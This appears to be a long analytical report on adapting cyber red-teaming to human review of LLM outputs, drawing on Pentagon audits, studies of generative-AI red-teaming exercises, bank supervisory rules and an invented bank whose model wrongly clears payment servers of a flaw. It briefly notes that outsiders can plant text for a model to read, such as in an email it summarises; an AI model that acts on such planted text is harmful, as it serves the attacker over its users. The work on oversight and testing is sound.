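All of these explanations are difficult to test because the reports list common weaknesses, and such a list will always have something on it. If 18 of 20 firms had poorly divided networks in one cycle and 6 of 20 in a later one, the weakness could appear in both reports despite the sector's great improvement. We would learn more by following particular findings at particular organisations, as American auditors have done.

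### The Pentagon's unfixed findings

The US Department of Defense had ten accredited cyber red teams in September 2019. They attack the networks and weapons systems of the department's components, which include the armed services, regional commands and agencies. In December 2012, the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), an internal watchdog, first reported on what happens to the red teams' findings. It found that the teams did not report their results effectively and that components did not effectively correct the faults or track those that remained. The components agreed with all of its recommendations and promised to act.

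More than seven years later, DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined whether components had corrected the faults from the earlier audit and newer ones that red teams had found in exercises, tests of new equipment and assessments of individual agencies. Components had corrected some of them, partly corrected others and left the rest. They had also not consistently entered the uncorrected faults in a plan of action and milestones, a formal list of outstanding work with deadlines. The public summary gives no overall count for each group, so the unfixed faults could have been a small minority or most of the total.

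After the auditors recommended action, US Southern Command, which is responsible for military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, sent evidence of its work on 19 of 41 faults (46 per cent). This figure may not be typical, because the auditors chose which organisations to examine.

The auditors' reasons were mostly organisational rather than technical. Components had not worked out how each fault could affect their missions, had not allocated resources by priority, or had not passed the red team's report to the people who needed it. Across the department, no organisation was responsible for making sure that components acted on the findings, and no process held them to account if they did not. Eligible Receiver had exposed a similar gap nearly 23 years earlier, when nobody was in charge of network defence.

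This evidence counters part of the defence of CBEST by showing that, at least in this organisation, some findings recurred because nobody fixed them. New firms cannot explain faults that auditors found in 2012 and that components had still not dealt with in 2020. Harder tests cannot explain them either, since the auditors were following up findings that the components already had. Changing systems might explain a few cases where a component was about to retire the equipment, but the component should have recorded that in its plan.

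The audit made 14 recommendations. One was that the Secretary of Defense should put an organisation in charge of reviewing red team reports for systemic faults and making components act on the most serious ones. In June 2026 a federal website that tracks such audits still listed four of the recommendations from DoD OIG (2020) as open. Three concern the number, training and tools of the red teams. The fourth is that Southern Command should rank its uncorrected faults by risk, fix the most serious at once and put the rest in an approved plan. An open recommendation does not prove that any particular fault remains, because the command may have done the work without satisfying the auditors. But six years is a long time for a recommendation that began with 41 faults to stay open. The recommendation to put an organisation in charge of reviewing reports is no longer on the list, which suggests that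 the department has made some progress.

Another Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives a more encouraging account. It oversees realistic testing of weapons and also sends red teams into military exercises to attack the commands taking part. Its *Cybersecurity* report for the 2018 fiscal year describes a major command where assessors found several faults that could affect its missions. The command's leaders reported the problem to their superiors and made fixing it a top priority. Within 60 days they had corrected every fault, and the assessors had confirmed the repairs.

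This command's leaders understood how the faults affected their missions, set priorities and answered to somebody above them, and the people who had found the faults came back to check the fixes. The Inspector General had found these things missing elsewhere. DOT&E calls this cycle "Find-Fix-Verify" and aims for it in every assessment. The case shows that a large military organisation can fix a full set of findings quickly, but it can't show how often the cycle works, because it is a single case picked as a good example.

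DOT&E assessed nine commands and four armed services in the 2023 fiscal year. According to its report for that year, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, commands "almost always" show improved network security and mission protection at their next assessment, because each assessment comes with recommendations. At several commands, outer defences had improved since earlier years, and defenders detected and responded faster. They also stopped the red team more often before it reached its objectives. Red teams that got inside a network still generally succeeded.

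Both offices may be right, because DOT&E looked at how a command performed overall while the Inspector General followed individual faults, and a command can improve while leaving many findings open. Southern Command was among the nine that DOT&E assessed in 2023, so both descriptions may apply to it. The Inspector General's evidence is more useful for judging whether organisations fix what red teams find, because that office looked for proof of each correction. DOT&E was also describing the benefits of its own programme. It had no comparable group of commands that went without assessments, so some of the improvement may have come from new equipment or other reforms.

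A weaker red team can also make a command look safer. In 2018 DOT&E reported that red teams were finding it harder to get in, partly because defences had improved and partly because the teams had too little time to prepare realistic attacks. It warned that unrealistic tests could give commanders "a false sense of confidence". Experienced testers were also leaving that year for commercial jobs with better pay or less travel. DOT&E carried out 49 cyber assessments in the 2022 fiscal year but lacked the people and resources to imitate hostile states well. By 2023 the red teams had lost many of their most skilled members, and DOT&E expected them to take many years to recover.

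Testing may become even scarcer. GAO (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a May 2025 order for DOT&E to cut its staff and drop work that the law does not require. The cyber assessments may survive because Congress ordered them, but a smaller office would probably find it harder to return and check repairs.

### Whether tested organisations suffer fewer breaches

The reasoning behind the claim about breaches is plausible. Real attackers use many of the same openings as red teams, and DOT&E noted in 2018 that both favour stolen passwords. Fixing each opening a red team finds should therefore make some attacks harder. For example, if a bank removes passwords from its shared drives, an intruder has fewer to steal.

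But an organisation can correct many findings and remain easy to break into. An attacker needs only one way in, so closing nine of ten openings might reduce the risk by much less than nine-tenths. Attackers also adapt, and DOT&E judged in 2018 that American defences were improving no faster than the abilities of likely adversaries. If that was true, a command could have done better at every assessment and still have been no safer in a real conflict.

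The CBEST regulators report what happened in simulated attacks, and the Pentagon's DOT&E reports how commands did at the next simulated attack. These are reasonable intermediate measures, but neither set of reports compares breaches at organisations that took tests with breaches at similar organisations that did not, so we cannot tell from them how many real breaches the tests prevented.

Simply comparing breaches at tested and untested firms could easily mislead. CBEST concentrates on the firms that matter most to the financial system, which are also attractive targets, so they might suffer more attacks than smaller untested firms even if the tests work well. Testing may also improve detection, so a bank could record more breaches after a test because it notices intruders it would once have missed.

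Small numbers also make it hard to measure whether testing works. Suppose 20 untested firms each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and testing halves that chance for 20 similar firms. On average, the untested group would have two breaches a year and the tested group would have one. But by chance, the tested group would have at least as many breaches as the untested group in almost two years out of five. A single year's figures could therefore make testing look useless even though it had halved the risk.

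Regulators could get better evidence by comparing serious incidents at firms that have completed a test with those at firms of similar size still waiting for their first. Doing this over several years and across many countries would remove much of the effect of firm size. DORA makes the comparison more practical, because financial firms must now report major technology incidents to the authorities, and many of the same authorities oversee the tests. The comparison would still have problems, since authorities may first test the firms that worry them most, and tested firms may report more incidents because they notice more.

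## Which parts of cyber red teaming carry over

An organisation that already pays people to attack its network might reasonably ask a similar team to attack its AI outputs. The case for this rests on five assumptions from cyber red teaming. The first is that people who did not build a system find faults that its builders miss. The second is that a successful break-in proves a fault exists. The third is that once a fault is fixed, nobody can exploit it again. The fourth is that knowing the likely attackers helps a team decide which faults to look for first. The fifth is that a test every few years is enough to keep up with changes. If all five also held for AI outputs, output review could copy the cyber model almost unchanged.

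*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, because most AI products consist of a model inside layers of ordinary software and an attacker will target the weakest part. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning the engagement beforehand or scanning the system for weaknesses. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the operations of Microsoft's AI red team, makes a similar argument in a Microsoft Research podcast. She wants security to expand to include AI, without a new industry forming alongside it.

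Others think that AI is fundamentally different from software. They propose separate centres for reporting AI faults and separate rewards for finding them, and they worry that applying cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software. That is a good answer when somebody is attacking an AI product. But the invented bank's LLM gave a wrong answer without being attacked, so for output review each of the five assumptions has to hold without an attacker.

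### Outsiders and what they know

The argument for using outsiders carries over most easily. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six public exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and in every one the red team exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The teams included hired experts, crowdworkers and other language models, so the result supports having a separate search for faults more than it supports using any particular kind of outsider.

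Outsiders with little time tend to look for faults that are easy to find. In the same six exercises, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were quickest to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts with more time explored their subjects in greater detail. Microsoft's red team also depends on specialists. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that in several operations the team asked them to judge content that neither its own members nor an LLM could assess.

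At the bank, even a reviewer who knew the payment system well would probably miss the error if she relied on the analyst's software list. She needs evidence that the analyst did not use. A cyber tester gets this automatically, because he probes the network itself rather than relying on the bank's description of it.

### Proving that an answer is wrong

In cyber red teaming, a successful break-in is enough to prove that a flaw exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that traditional security faults are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade by severity. When a model gives an apparently harmful answer, someone must still work out how often it would do so, why it did and whether the answer counts as harmful at all. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes how this kept judges at GRT 2, a successor to the DEF CON contest, working through the weekend to assess every submitted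 report by hand.

Factual errors are less subjective than offensive content, but a reviewer has to establish the truth before she can report one. She can look up a suspect citation in a minute or two, but she has to wait for the supplier to reply before she can check the answer about the payment servers. She may have to redo the analysis to check an estimate of how many customers would leave after a price rise, and two careful analysts could still disagree.

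Reviewing an LLM's answers can use up much of the time the LLM saved. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to answer a question by hand and ten minutes with an LLM. If a reviewer needs 90 minutes to prove or refute each answer, reviewing all of them uses up more than four-fifths of the saving. Reviewing one answer in ten takes an average of only nine minutes per answer, but leaves 90% of the answers unexamined.

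A cyber red team seldom needs a formal way to settle disputes over whether it got in. Flaws in some AI outputs are similarly easy to demonstrate. If a reviewer finds an ordinary input that crashes a program written by a model, anyone can repeat the test. Sums and quotations are also fairly easy to check conclusively. With most analysis, though, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong, so the organisation needs an agreed way to settle disputes between her and the person who wants to use the output.

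### Correcting the answer but not the model

Engineers can often fix a software fault by changing a little code, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many well-known AI faults have no known fix. For example, researchers have spent more than a decade studying slight changes to images that make an AI misclassify them, and have made little progress in preventing the errors.

They point out that computer security also has faults that cannot be fully fixed. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Defenders block known attacks and add other layers of protection. The comparison with AI is fair, but it means an organisation should expect to manage many of its model's errors indefinitely.

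If the bank's reviewer corrects an answer, the model stays the same. Even if the model's developer changed it, the bank would struggle to confirm that the change had worked, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. If the changed model still made the error once in every 20 attempts on average, ten reruns would all be correct about 60 per cent of the time. Fifty reruns, the number Bullwinkel and colleagues used for each prompt when they tested an image generator for gender bias, would all be correct about 8 per cent of the time.

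The bank has more control over what surrounds the model. It can add the contents of packages to its software list, or require analysts to ask suppliers about bundled components. Majumdar and colleagues would have red teams start from this wider view and examine both governance and technology, from the decision to use AI at all to the system's retirement. Managers, lawyers and risk staff would take part. The team would ask what the organisation had done, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real use.

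At the bank, that question leads to the software list, and perhaps to the rule that lets one analyst close a ticket alone. But a team free to examine everything from purchasing to data storage could spend months without checking a single answer. Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their proposed framework, and they concede that lessons from cybersecurity "may not hold" for AI, because it behaves probabilistically and is entangled with the people who use it. Their approach is still the better guide to lasting fixes, because it directs attention to causes the organisation can change.

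### Ranking errors without an enemy

Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams choose their targets as cyber red teams do, by studying likely attackers. But no one intends a model's ordinary mistakes, so a profile of criminal gangs would not tell a bank which answers to check. Studying attackers is useful where outsiders can put text in front of the model, for instance in an email that it summarises, because they may have caused a wrong output deliberately.

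Microsoft's red team starts with the possible damage and works backwards to what might cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when someone elicits it on purpose. They also note that the same LLM is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

This way of setting priorities also comes from cybersecurity. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Microsoft Research podcast that organisations cannot defend everything and need "a hierarchy of harm".

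Suppose that at the invented bank, one answer in 50 about security flaws is wrong, and each uncaught error costs £500,000 on average. One meeting summary in ten is wrong, at an average cost of £50. Each unreviewed security answer then carries an expected loss of £10,000, compared with £5 for each summary. The reviewer should spend her time on the security answers, although the summaries are wrong five times as often. A real bank would have much rougher figures, but the gap is so wide that even large errors in them wouldn't change the conclusion.

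Catching only some of the problems also helps more when there is no enemy. An attacker looks for whatever opening remains, but a model's errors are not aimed at the reviewer's weak spots. If all errors were equally harmful, a reviewer who caught nine out of ten would prevent about nine-tenths of the damage. However, the errors she misses may be the subtle ones that do the most harm.

### A continuous supply of outputs

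The EU's rules allow a three-year gap between cyber tests. This is tolerable, if not ideal, because much of the network that testers attack in March will still be there in April. But an answer that an LLM writes in April is new, so a review in March could not have covered it. A visiting team that checked every output for two weeks a year would see only about 4 per cent of the year's outputs.

Those two weeks might still expose the incomplete software list, so an occasional intensive exercise is worthwhile. But the supplier could update the model a month later, and staff will keep finding new uses for it. Majumdar and colleagues call for continued monitoring after the first exercise, because testing before launch cannot reveal every problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, since a repair can introduce new risks.

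Cybersecurity has begun to rely less on occasional tests. Majumdar and colleagues describe automated tools that continuously probe an organisation's defences. Output review needs some form of continuous checking from the start. Proof takes a lot of work, so most organisations will have to choose which outputs get it.

### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a January 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and four colleagues, argued that some uses of AI red teaming verged on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. It accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to offering such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every risk.

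Feffer and his colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes were adequate. The researchers also suspected that an internal team might never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to ship the product, while an external team might recommend it but lack the power to block one.

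Releasing a model after a red team has found faults can be reasonable, since the developer may have fixed them. The six exercises also date from 2023 or earlier and came from public reports, so they can't show what developers do now. The risk raised by the criticism is still real for output review, because a bank could check 500 answers a month and report that number to its board as an achievement without ever holding an answer back.

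Later writers accept much of this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) agrees that red teaming is no "silver bullet" and argues for public exercises run by third parties. *AI Red Teaming*, from the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats the practice as part of the wider testing and evaluation that software developers have used for more than four decades, and warns AI evaluators against recreating methods that already exist. Three of the five people who made the original criticism, including Feffer, have since helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which proposes that AI red teams adopt the formal duties and reporting habits of cybersecurity.

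Borrowing practices from cyber red teams could make output review more orderly, but it can't supply evidence that those practices work, because cybersecurity lacks that evidence. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls sixty years of setting computer security standards and testing systems against them "at best a partial success". Martin told the podcast that good measures of what works in cybersecurity are very hard to find. He also warned about organisations that tick a box for each assessment without asking what the result means.

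### What to keep and what to replace

Output review needs substitutes for the parts of cyber practice that depend on an attacker or a stable target. An organisation has to prove a flaw with evidence from outside the model instead of a break-in, and fix it mostly by changing inputs and procedures instead of applying a patch. It has to set priorities by likely damage instead of the attacker's aims, and review selected outputs continuously instead of running scheduled tests. Independence, rules of engagement, joint replay and tracked findings would be useful even without an attacker, so an organisation can keep them with only modest changes.

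An independent red team also needs the power to act on its findings. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which compares eight fields, notes that cybersecurity tests may serve mainly to provide insight into risk, without triggering enforcement. That may be enough for a network that can be fixed later, but not for an AI output that somebody is about to use.

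Rules of engagement are the terms that a red team and its host agree before a test. In Sinha and colleagues' scheme, the host defines the scope and the results it wants, and legally protects testers who act in good faith. The red team uses its experience to help shape the rules, then follows them. For output review, the rules could state which outputs the reviewer may examine, whom she may contact, how long she may hold an answer and who decides when she and the analyst disagree. The bank would need to settle in advance, for example, whether the reviewer may scan live payment servers.

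Joint replay works differently when an AI has done part of the work. The reviewer and the analyst can still go back over the case together, as cyber testers and defenders do, and may discover that the analyst never knew the list left out the contents of packages. But people still understand little about why a model gave a particular answer, so the replay depends on the bank having kept the question, the list and the original answer.

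Tracking makes sure that somebody acts on what the reviewer finds. Westerhoff describes her team as an "indicator light" and says that other people at Microsoft are the mechanics. Bullwinkel and colleagues confirm that product teams are responsible for repairs. A bank using another company's model has nobody who can repair the model itself. It must give each finding to somebody who can change its cause, or nobody will be responsible for fixing the faults, as happened at the Pentagon.

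Sinha and colleagues also recommend recording an unfixable weakness as a class, with each case listed under it. At the bank, the class would be "the software list omits the contents of packages", and the wrong answer about the payment servers would be one case. The class would stay open even after that answer was corrected and its case closed.

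## Setting up a review function

An organisation that wants to red team its AI outputs has to decide who reviews them, which ones the reviewer sees and when, whom she reports to, what she can stop, and who rules when an analyst disagrees with her. These choices depend on one another. For example, a reviewer who can hold an answer has to see it before anyone acts on it, and few firms could review every answer that early.

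### Which outputs to review

It makes sense to start with the damage a wrong output could do. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use generative AI and AI agents, which take actions themselves. According to *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the factors the OCC considers include the consequences of a failure and whether the bank could reverse them. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

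The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. Anyone can reopen a closed ticket, but nobody will until they learn that the answer was wrong, and by then an intruder may have used the flaw. The bank should therefore ask what could happen between the mistake and its discovery, and whether it could undo the damage.

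Novelty also matters, because the bank doesn't yet know how often a model errs on a new kind of question. The Federal Reserve similarly advises extra analysis when a bank extends a conventional model beyond its original use. A new model version or a new source of data should count as novel too, even if the question is familiar.

The invented bank might review every answer that would leave a payment system unrepaired, release money or tell customers something about their accounts. It could also review the first 20 answers in any new use and a small random sample of everything else. It would include the random sample because the other rules cover only the dangers it has already thought of.

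The analyst should not decide whether his answer needs review. The wrong answer about the payment servers seemed clear to him, so he would probably have called it low-risk. It is safer to select answers for review using facts that the ticketing software can read, such as which system the ticket concerns.

### Before use or afterwards

Most organisations will need to review AI outputs both before and after use. Review before use can prevent harm, but it causes delay. Reviewing a sample afterwards delays nobody and can still expose a bad data source or a careless procedure, but it comes too late for any sampled answers that people have already acted on.

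The harm from a delay depends on what happens during the wait. A ticket about a software flaw can safely stay open for a few hours, since staff will keep treating the servers as possibly exposed. Holding an answer for review when it recommends freezing a hijacked account would leave the thief with access, so the bank should freeze the account first and review the answer straight afterwards.

Urgent cases need their own rule. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes have to use a conventional model before validating it, and suggests limiting the model's use, monitoring it more closely and telling the people affected about its limitations. A bank could treat an urgent LLM answer the same way, by marking it as unreviewed, restricting what staff may do with it and setting a deadline for the review.

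### What happens to red teams inside companies

Reviewers can also arrive too late for their findings to be welcome. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They included technology company staff, contractors, university researchers and engineers who did the work alongside another job. The researchers found them through professional and social networks and referrals from early participants. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the remaining 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two coders looked for themes in the transcripts.

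Red teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before its release. A serious finding then meant expensive rework and a delayed launch, so managers resisted. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another had broken into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product through a flaw the defenders had no way to fix. Managers at first thought his team's fake disaster reports might make good publicity, but later they angrily ordered the team to stop.

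Ren and colleagues use "inertia" for a different problem, in which red teamers grow too familiar with the system and its makers. One participant said testers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults along those lines and became less creative. A third problem, which the researchers call "mediocracy", is doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One expert had to check whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the 4,000 to 5,000 terms on an official list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

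Red teams were also small and often junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

These interviews show how pressure on a red team works, but not how common it is. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and the study contains few views from the managers they complained about, who might have thought some findings trivial. The participants were also testing AI systems, not reviewing individual answers. Still, the timing problem could easily arise in output review. Once the analyst has told his director that the payment servers are safe, he has a reason to resist a correction because it will embarrass him. The reviewer should therefore see the answer before the analyst passes it on.

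### Three places to put the reviewers

Reviewers can sit inside each team, at a central desk or in an outside firm.

A reviewer inside the security team knows the systems and can start at once. But she learns the same habits as the analyst, relies on the same software list, and may have a boss who wants tickets closed quickly. A reviewer at a central desk needs time to understand each team's work, but she is more independent and can notice that four teams have made the same mistake because they all use that list. The Federal Reserve asks banks to watch for this kind of shared dependence among conventional models.

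Contractors can bring expertise that the bank lacks, but they need a briefing, access to confidential systems and supervision. They are also less independent than they look. Ren and colleagues interviewed one man whose boss wanted the defenders to win and another whose weather test was stopped by managers, and both worked for outside firms.

To compare reviewing time, suppose the bank selects 400 outputs a month, a reviewer from within the team needs 45 minutes for each, and reviewers from outside it need longer because they know less about its work.

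| | Inside each team | Central desk | Outside contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Hours per month | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Cost per hour | £60 | £60 | £130 |
| Cost per month | £18,000 | £24,000 | £65,000 |

The central desk costs £6,000 a month more than reviewers inside the teams. If an uncaught error costs £500,000, the desk covers that difference by catching one more error every seven years than they would. To break even against the desk, contractors would have to catch about one more a year than it does. The real figures would vary widely, but where errors are this expensive, the number of errors reviewers catch matters more than what the reviewers cost.

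Most large organisations would probably do best with a central desk to review outputs that could do serious harm and reviewers inside the teams for the rest. Contractors could cover specialist subjects and occasionally check the desk's work. A firm too small for a desk could have two teams review each other's outputs.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large firms divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The first is the business, the people who take risks in their work and must manage them. The second is the risk function, which sets limits and challenges the business. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that managers cannot easily suppress its conclusions.

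At the invented bank, the analyst and his manager are in the first line, as is any reviewer inside their team. The central desk belongs in the second line. Internal auditors would examine a selection of closed tickets to see whether the desk received the right ones, whether it looked beyond the text, and whether anyone ignored its findings. They should not run the desk, because they would later have to judge their own work. For a similar reason, the reviewer should not write the corrected answer, and if she does, somebody else has to review it.

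Three lines of review do not guarantee three independent checks. If a bank's analyst, reviewer and auditor all consult the same incomplete software list, they will all make the same mistake, and the bank will have paid for extra checks that do not catch it.

The principle of effective challenge helps here because it concerns what reviewers can do, wherever they sit in the organisation. American regulators set it out in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 replacement refers to expertise, independence and standing. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function, so moving a timid reviewer from the first line to the second would achieve little.

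Incentives still matter, even though the new definition leaves the word out. The reviewer's pay and promotion should not depend on the analyst's manager or on how fast tickets close. She could report to the head of risk and have the right to take serious disagreements to the board's risk committee. The contractor whose boss wanted the defenders to win apparently had nobody else to tell.

### Holding an answer and settling disputes

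The reviewer needs the power to hold an answer, and the ticketing software should enforce the hold by keeping the ticket open. Otherwise, a busy analyst can act on the answer before reading the reviewer's comments. The OCC takes a similar view of human oversight. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a designated reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt what the system does, and merely clicking a button to approve it may not count as oversight.

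A hold also needs a time limit, perhaps two hours for urgent tickets and one working day for others, so that a slow reviewer cannot stop the bank's work. When time runs out, the dispute should go to someone more senior while the answer stays on hold, because if the hold simply expired, the analyst could get his way by waiting.

Many disputes will end once both sides agree on what evidence would settle them. If the analyst thinks the component is absent and the reviewer thinks it may be inside a package, a scan or a call to the supplier will show who is right. Other disputes depend on judgement, such as whether a forecast is reliable enough to publish. The bank should name in advance an executive, other than the analyst's manager, to decide these.

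The executive may decide to use an answer that the reviewer has put on hold. That is sometimes right, since the reviewer can be wrong and delay can do more harm than the error. But the executive should accept the risk in writing and set a date to reconsider it, and the risk committee should see a list of these decisions. If the executive overruled nine holds out of ten, either the reviewer raises too many false alarms or the executive isn't listening. The committee can check what happened later in those cases to help tell which.

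### What current rules require

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, so a bank that still cites SR 11-7 as the basis for its AI controls is relying on a withdrawn document. SR 26-2 would not give the bank much support either, because it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It is also not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, said the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

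The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. It covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", following the American government's new terminology, and lists red team testing and independent challenge among the ways to show that controls work. But the OCC wrote it for examiners, and it imposes no new requirements on banks. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

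Supervisors can still ask difficult questions without a binding rule. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, states that the three American regulators have asked banks how they monitor and approve AI agents' actions and whether people take part in key decisions. It also describes the Bank of England pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

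In Britain, the main guidance is the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. It calls for independent, effective challenge of models, including AI models, but has no separate rules for generative AI.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

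These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The invented bank's question about a software flaw would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not require anyone to review the answer. Even where the article applies, the trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

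### When outputs outgrow the reviewers

A review function with the right powers can still fail because it has too much to read. The best evidence for this comes from software development, where engineers submit each proposed change as a pull request that colleagues can review before it goes into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so it may not have caused all of the increase. The study's main estimate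 of the increase associated with AI was 1.46-fold.

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and about half continued to receive human approval without a comment.

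The change is larger in absolute terms. For every 100 pull requests in the baseline period, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at baseline, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. Human reviewers wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they could not keep up with the growing total.

Records from open-source projects are less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed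 the gap. This suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than human-written code. Reviewers may therefore skip AI code more often than human code but work harder on the AI code they do review.

The usual measures of quality barely changed at the company that He and colleagues studied. The company merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91 per cent, which the researchers call essentially flat. The share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. A manager looking at these figures could easily conclude that the loss of human review had not mattered.

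The flat revert rate counts against the fear that reviewers let through many changes that visibly broke the product, since engineers would then have reverted more changes. In the same study, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

But engineers revert a change only if somebody notices that it is wrong and decides to undo it. A security hole can stay in a program for years before anyone finds it, and engineers may repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. With less human review, fewer people may notice faults. A steady revert rate can also hide a growing number of reverts. If the rate stays at 2 per cent, tripling the changes triples the reverts. The invented bank's closed ticket would never appear in this measure, since nobody knew there was anything to undo.

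The rates may have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch, or because people kept reading the riskiest changes, so the flat rates do not show that human review was useless before. Telling these explanations apart would require a direct test, such as closely examining a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human. The same advice applies to output review. Suppose one reviewer at the bank can properly check 120 answers a month and the selection rules begin to send her 240. The bank can hire another reviewer, let the queue grow or narrow the rules. If it does nothing, she will probably spend half as long on each answer and approve more of them without looking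 beyond the text. This is the worst outcome because the record will show that she reviewed all 240.

### One review from start to finish

The analyst at the invented bank copies the model's answer into the ticket and tries to close it. The ticket concerns payment servers, so the ticketing software keeps it open and sends it to the review desk. The reviewer receives the security notice, the analyst's question, the software list and the model's answer.

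She begins by splitting the answer into claims that she can check separately.

| Claim | What she checks it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The notice concerns this component | The notice | True |
| An attacker could use the flaw to take control of a machine | The notice | True |
| The component is not on the payment servers | The server inventory | False |
| The flaw therefore does not affect the payment servers | The claim above | Unsupported |

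The decision to close the ticket depends on the third claim. If the model had exaggerated what an attacker could do, closing the ticket would do the bank little harm. But if the component is on the servers, closing the ticket would leave them exposed. She therefore spends only a few minutes on the first two claims and most of her time on the third.

The software list matches the model's answer, but she asks whether the list would look any different if the model were wrong. It would not, because it leaves out the contents of packages, so she needs evidence that could contradict the answer. The bank also keeps a server inventory, which a scanning program compiles each night from the files on every machine. She searches it for the component and finds a vulnerable version on 12 of the 40 payment servers, inside a package from another supplier.

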